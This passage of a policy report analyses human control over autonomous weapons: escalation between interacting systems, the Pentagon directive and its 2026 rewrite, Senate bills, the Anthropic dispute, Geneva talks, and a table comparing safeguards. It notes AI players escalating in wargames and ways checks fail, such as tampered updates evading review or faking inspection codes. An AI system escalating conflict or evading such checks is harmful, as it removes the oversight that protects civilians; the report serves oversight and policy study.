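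With ten incidents, the risk of each would have to fall to about 2.1% to bring the yearly chance of escalation back to 19%. Expected harm also depends on severity. The two crewed incidents produce an average of 0.2 escalations a year and the ten drone incidents produce 0.4, so the expected harm is the same if an escalation that begins with a drone does half as much damage as one that begins with a crewed vehicle.

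These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. Earlier incidents also affect later ones. Two governments might learn from each incident how to keep the next one small, or a run of losses might exhaust their patience, as it did in RAND's game.

### When both sides' machines respond to each other

People can tell little about what the owner of an approaching drone wants, and autonomy can make this harder. A crewed or remotely piloted aircraft has someone who can answer a radio call and explain a sudden turn, but an autonomous vehicle with no link to an operator may not. It might turn because of an order, an obstacle-avoidance rule, a false satellite signal or a fault. The Ukrainian drones that strayed into the Baltic states in 2026 show the problem, since a lost drone and an attacking one can look the same on radar. The owner can plausibly call an attack a malfunction, which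 might help both sides back down, but a government could also disbelieve a true report of a malfunction.

Speed removes another safeguard, the time to reconsider. The president was able to call off the 2019 strikes on Iran because he had time to change his mind. An autonomous vessel that fires back within two seconds leaves no time to consult anyone, and the other government sees only that the vessel fired. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding the signals an opponent sends to calm a crisis. If a warship turns away to show restraint, software might misclassify the turn as a move into firing position.

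Two autonomous systems can make this worse by reacting to each other. Suppose system A responds to every action with 1.2 times the force, while system B responds with 0.9 times the force, which by itself would calm things down. Together they multiply the force by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08 each round, so it grows about tenfold in 30 rounds. At two seconds a round, this takes one minute. If each round took an hour because officials had to approve it, they would have 30 chances to stop. If A's factor were 1.1, the product would be 0.99 and the exchange would slowly die down. Engineers who tested either system alone would not find the problem, and neither side is likely to show the other its software.

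Automated systems can escalate by reacting to each other, as two sellers' pricing programs did on Amazon in 2011. One priced a book on fly genetics slightly below its rival's price and the other about 27% above, and the price passed $23 million before anyone intervened. Armed machines do not escalate in such smooth steps, and they run out of ammunition. A force can also limit what its machines may do without approval, although a strict limit could leave them unable to defend themselves.

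The military version, which some analysts call a "flash war", still rests on theory and wargames. No public account describes opposing autonomous systems driving each other into a wider conflict, and in all four air and sea incidents a person decided to shoot, intercept or seize. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the concern, including the risk that autonomous weapons could act so fast that they cause unintended escalation.

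Newer wargames let AI models make the decisions. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. They say it is still unknown why AI players escalate. The cause may be a player's training, its instructions or the way the scenario describes the crisis, and each would need a different remedy. These games also test how models choose a country's strategy, which is a different task from steering a boat or deciding whether to fire at a drone.

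## Do the rules on human control achieve it?

The rules achieve human control only in part. US policy requires weapons to allow people to use their judgment, but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and no treaty does either. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two more years developing an international instrument, without deciding whether it will be binding. Each measure under discussion works against some failures but not others, and outsiders can check very few of them.

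### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The US directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09, requires designs that let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the Department of Defense does not define "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where and when to launch a weapon, so a weapon that then picks its own targets can comply. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense and other outlets that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon.

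In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That phrase does not appear in the directive, which sets out how to get approval for weapons that attack without anyone authorising each strike. The official may have been describing current practice, which can change without a change in the rules.

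The directive is more specific about limits, requiring a weapon to complete its attack within the area and time its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get input from an operator. A drone that has lost its link may therefore carry on alone within those limits, but if it can't stay within them it would have to break off, because it can't contact an operator.

The controls must also show clearly which actions the operator performs and which the system performs. This could prevent a mistake like that of the Patriot officer who, in Hawley's account, readied the launchers without realising they would fire.

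Weapons need a legal review and realistic tests against an opponent who adapts. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The exceptions are:

- semi-autonomous weapons, if nobody intends to use them autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, if they target equipment and not people
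- operator-supervised weapons that defend unmanned vehicles, again only against equipment
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment

An unmanned vessel that shoots down approaching drones could therefore be exempt from the senior review, even though a mistaken shot could start a confrontation between two states. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review if the military need is urgent.

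A commander who wants to use a semi-autonomous weapon autonomously needs specific approval, unless another exception applies. On paper, this closes an obvious loophole. But according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), the Pentagon has repeatedly declined to say which weapons have been through the review. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether officials have ever rejected one.

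The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how the Pentagon follows its broader AI guidelines by surveying officials from ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including weapons and tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The division that helps projects follow the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

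Ten projects are too few to give a reliable rate for all 300, and some were at an early stage. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are less binding than the directive. But the directive also relies on monitoring after fielding, which needs staff, and the Pentagon's operational test office faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026).

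### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the policy every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI, and argues that competitors are deploying autonomous systems with little regard for human oversight. It calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment while "maintaining rigorous oversight", and requires AI that people can monitor and correct.

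Hegseth made a similar case for speed in September, complaining that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times. The targeting doctrine revised in April also says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems", though it acknowledges serious moral and legal dilemmas, NDTV reports.

An interceptor may have only seconds to fire, but that does not justify shortening the months spent testing it. A better argument for faster approval comes from Ukraine, where researchers say Russia can modify a drone again after two or three months. If testing takes a year, the weapon could be approved for conditions that no longer exist.

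Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, objected in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, warning that weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly troops or on civilians in allied countries (Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, 2026). A country that suffered such an attack might restrict US bases or overflights, which would give an opponent a reason to cause one, for instance by deceiving a hastily fielded weapon. Gallego asked for answers by 26 June. The week after he wrote the letter, he told NOTUS that he had not heard back.

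Horowitz was less worried about the update, because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons. But he wanted Congress to write into law the human role in decisions to use force.

The 90 days ended on 3 September. No revised directive was public as of early December, though the Pentagon could have finished one without publishing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Work on the new Autonomous Warfare Command is continuing. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials plan to send the president their choice of commander by 7 January 2027. According to the memo she obtained, if Congress does not pass the required legislation, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

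### What the Senate would add

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee added rules on autonomous weapons to its draft of the annual defence bill. The draft would ban lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). It would also forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon.

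The committee tries to explain what judgment involves. According to Liang, people must be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or stop it, and take manual control if it fails. The weapon must also give them adequate information and record how it selected targets. NOTUS still reports that the bill falls short of detailing what human judgment would look like. Both descriptions can be right, because the requirements cover what the weapon must make possible, but not how long a person must look at a target or what they must check.

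The draft's phrase "ultimate human responsibility" also appears in a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, and the committee adopted large parts of that bill. The U.S. Senate's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* (2026) defines the phrase as a commander's or operator's ability to exercise "informed human agency". This means understanding the situation in which the weapon operates, supervising or stopping its use of force, and ensuring that it complies with the law.

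Kelly's bill weakens several of these duties with the words "when appropriate given system design". The Pentagon could argue that this exempts a drone designed to fly without a receiver from the requirement for a stop command. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes Kelly's amendment as blocking the removal of people from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Whether it would do so depends on how much of the "when appropriate" wording survives.

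The committee relied even more on a bill by Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The Office of Senator Chris Coons' *RAIDA One Pager* (2026) says that operators would have to be able to monitor any AI-enabled system, detect unintended behaviour and switch it off. But Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) quotes a memo that requires the override only "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold". That would end the requirement just as operators were becoming most inclined to trust the machine. Also, no test can show that a weapon will withstand a deception that nobody has tried yet.

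The House committee's version mostly tells the Pentagon to update its own policy. A separate bill from members of both parties would require "meaningful human oversight or a human decision-maker in the loop" for intentionally lethal strikes, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The "or" would allow oversight alone, which could mean watching a strike without approving it. The defence bill had not passed by mid-November, when The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called its future uncertain. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress.

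### May a supplier set limits?

The Senate acted after a dispute about whether a company can restrict what the military does with its AI. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic, a US developer of large AI models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with what Liang calls unprecedented coercive actions.

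The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can disable an AI system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The government argues that commanders answer to elected leaders, and that a supplier's veto would interfere with that chain of command.

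Coons and Reed sided with the company. *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026) accuses the Pentagon of trying "to blacklist and discriminate against certain AI companies" for insisting on safeguards.

A Pentagon official has said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. If so, a limit on fully autonomous weapons would not have affected current operations, but it would have ruled out some systems that the new targeting doctrine anticipates. The two sides therefore disagreed mainly about future weapons and who should decide on them.

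A supplier's limits on how the military uses its model are also weak. The company may be unable to see how the model is used on a classified network. If it could switch the model off remotely, an intruder in its systems might be able to do the same during a battle. And many armed drones use small recognition models that anyone can download, so no supplier is in a position to object.

### Two more years in Geneva

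International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. It requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, but it contains no specific rule on how much control a person must have over a weapon.

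On 4 September 2026 a group of government experts agreed by consensus on elements of a possible instrument. They did not settle whether it should be a treaty, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Leaving that open made agreement easier, since a government may accept wording in guidelines that it would reject in a binding text.

The treaty's review conference had to decide what to do with those elements. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker result. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the participants agreed to "develop" an instrument instead, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop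 international 'killer robots' pact* reports.

Governments usually expect to sign a text they negotiate, but one they develop can end up as voluntary guidelines. Under the new mandate, the expert group has two years to write the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, including whether it should become a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, as saying the path to a binding instrument is "still open". But the convention works by consensus, so a single state can block such an instrument.

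Governments and organisations have different reasons for their positions:

**The United States and Russia** opposed a binding agreement. Both have long argued that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. The Trump administration also wants to adopt AI faster than its competitors, and a binding rule could slow that adoption.

China proposed a narrow definition of autonomous weapons in a 2018 position paper for the Geneva talks. The definition listed five features, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it was activated. A drone with a working stop command would fall outside it, so China could support a ban on weapons that meet the definition while keeping most of the ones it is likely to want.

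Ukraine has military reasons to avoid a rule that a person must approve every attack, because its Octopus interceptor does not wait for a person to approve each interception. A ban that covered only weapons aimed at people would affect the Octopus far less.

Most states want a treaty, and in October 163 backed a UN resolution calling for negotiations. They could write a treaty outside the convention, as governments did with anti-personnel mines in 1997, but it would not bind the military powers that refused to join.

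**The International Committee of the Red Cross** wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and to restrict the rest. It argues that a user who cannot predict or limit a weapon's effects may be unable to protect civilians as the law requires.

**Campaigners** want similar prohibitions. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a loss of accountability. The three groups wanted states to negotiate a protocol within one year, before armed forces come to depend on the weapons.

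### Control or command?

Campaigners often ask for "meaningful human control", but the phrase has no agreed meaning. On a strict reading, a person must understand and approve each attack. On a looser one, a person need only choose the type of target, the area and the time, and be able to predict roughly what the weapon will do. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College told Small Wars Journal that both this phrase and the American "appropriate human judgment" are open to interpretation. Another interviewee said that ambiguity serves those who deploy the weapons.

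"Meaningful human command" applies a different test, judging control by the authority a commander has delegated rather than by each decision the machine makes. The advance control directives described earlier, which a commander writes before launch, are one version of this idea.

The idea fits how armies already work, since a general does not approve every shot a platoon fires. Unlike approval of each attack, it also works when the link fails. But a soldier can notice that an order no longer makes sense and refuse to carry it out, while software continues within its limits unless somebody has foreseen the problem.

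The drone that hit the civilian truck after losing its link fails the strict control test, because nobody approved the attack on that truck. It might pass the command test if the officer had written an advance control directive. But if the officer also knew that most of the software's alerts on that road would be wrong, the delegation would have been reckless, however carefully the officer wrote the directive. Command is therefore meaningful only if the commander knows the error rate in the conditions at hand, which can only be learned from testing.

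Command is the only practical option of the two for a submerged craft, because nobody can approve an attack while the craft is out of contact. An armed land vehicle, by contrast, can usually stop and hold its fire until someone responds, so a force has less reason to let it attack without approval.

### Seven measures against four failures

The proposals rely on much the same measures. The table compares how each measure would work if the supervisor were overloaded, the link failed, an opponent deceived the sensors, or someone tampered with a software update.

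| Measure | Overloaded supervisor | Lost link | Deceived sensor | Compromised update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each attack | Stops attacks nobody reviewed, but not rushed approvals | Works if the vehicle holds fire | Helps if the operator has better information | Works only if the new code can't bypass it |
| Veto | Fails if the operator is too slow | Fails | Helps if the operator notices in time | Works only if the new code obeys it |
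| Limits on area, time and target type | Reduce the number of requests | Limit the possible harm | The time limit holds, but the others can fail | Hold only if the new code can't change them |
| Legal review | Can make approval depend on staffing | Can forbid some uses without a link | Can forbid use near civilians | Does little |
| Testing | Shows how many requests a person can judge | Checks the lost-link behaviour | Finds known deceptions | Helps if the force tests the update itself |
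| Logging | Reveals rushed approvals afterwards | Preserves the settings, perhaps not the last images | May preserve the misleading image | Identifies the version, if the code can't alter the log |
| Shut-off | Helps if someone notices the problem | Works only if it is automatic | Helps if someone notices the problem | Works only if the new code can't block it |

**Approval and veto** differ most when the operator is overloaded. In the earlier example of five simultaneous requests, the fifth drone would hold its fire if it needed approval, but would attack without review if the operator only had a veto.

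Requiring an operator's approval is less useful against deception when the operator sees only the drone's camera image. A person will recognise a car with a strange pattern on its roof but may be fooled by a good dummy tank. Checking another source, such as a radar image, would help more than looking at the same picture again.

**Limits on area and time** keep working without a link or an attentive operator. Suppose 32 civilian vehicles and no military ones use a road each hour, and the drone's software wrongly flags 5% of civilian vehicles as military. The chance of at least one false flag in an hour is 1 − 0.95³², or about 81%. If the drone may attack for only 15 minutes, it encounters eight vehicles and the chance falls to about 34%. That is still high, so a time limit can't compensate for poor recognition software. A limit on target type gives no extra protection here, because the software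 has already misclassified the civilian vehicle as military.

A false satellite signal can defeat a limit on where a drone operates, because the drone may calculate that it is inside the permitted zone when it is over a town. An onboard timer still works, because it does not depend on the drone's position.

Testing has to be extensive enough to show that a system meets the standard the force needs. In the earlier example, a recogniser had to wrongly flag only about one civilian object in 1,000 for 95% of its alerts to be correct. A recogniser with that error rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 civilian objects without a mistake. Engineers who want 95% confidence that the rate is lower therefore need to test it on about 3,000 varied civilian objects without one false flag.

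They may need to repeat this after every update to the recognition software. Simulation makes it affordable, provided the simulated images resemble the battlefield.

The Pentagon's directive requires new tests after software changes, and a new senior review if the algorithms differ substantially from the approved version. A saboteur would make a harmful change look small to avoid that review.

**Update rules** can make tampering harder. Since September 2026 the Pentagon has treated AI-written code as unverified. A person must approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, and software teams must record which models they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The same policy encourages departments to reuse one another's code, which saves money but spreads any hidden flaw more widely. A force could install each update on a few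 vehicles first and wait before sending it to the rest, but this would not catch malicious code that stays inactive until a later date.

The surest protection against a bad update is a part the update cannot change. A separate circuit could keep the warhead disarmed until it receives a valid approval, and disarm it again when a timer runs out. It would add some cost and weight, and its makers would have to protect it from tampering too.

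**An automatic shut-off** could work without a link if the vehicle disarms itself whenever it stops receiving a regular signal from its operator. But a jammer could then disarm every vehicle within its range. Autonomy was meant to keep vehicles working despite jamming, so a force that expects jamming will be reluctant to use this method.

**Legal review** can restrict how the force uses the weapon, and **logging** can help people find the cause of a mistake before it happens again, but neither stops an attack in progress. Kelly's bill would create a central record of failures and near misses, modelled on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report safety problems.

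### What outsiders can check

An outside expert can examine a captured drone and see whether it has a receiver, as Ukrainians did with the V2U. Its fuel or battery limits how far it can fly. Almost everything else in the table depends on software, settings or orders. Another state cannot see whether an operator really considered a target, how long the operator had to veto an attack, which area the drone was allowed to search or what an update changed. Armed forces rarely publish test results and legal reviews.

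Under Kelly's bill, Congress would receive classified briefings on the incident records. The briefings would allow some supervision from outside the Pentagon but would not reassure a foreign government.

An army could make its logs harder to falsify by calculating a digital fingerprint of the log after each attack and giving it to a neutral body. The fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character of the log, but it doesn't reveal what the log contains. If investigators later obtained the log, they could recalculate the code and check whether anyone had edited the log since. They still could not tell whether the log was accurate and complete in the first place.

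Inspectors could use the same method to check that a vehicle runs an approved program. They would need to read its memory themselves, because tampered software could return the expected code. A state would have to let foreign inspectors examine a weapon whose weaknesses it wants to hide, and it could install different software after they left.
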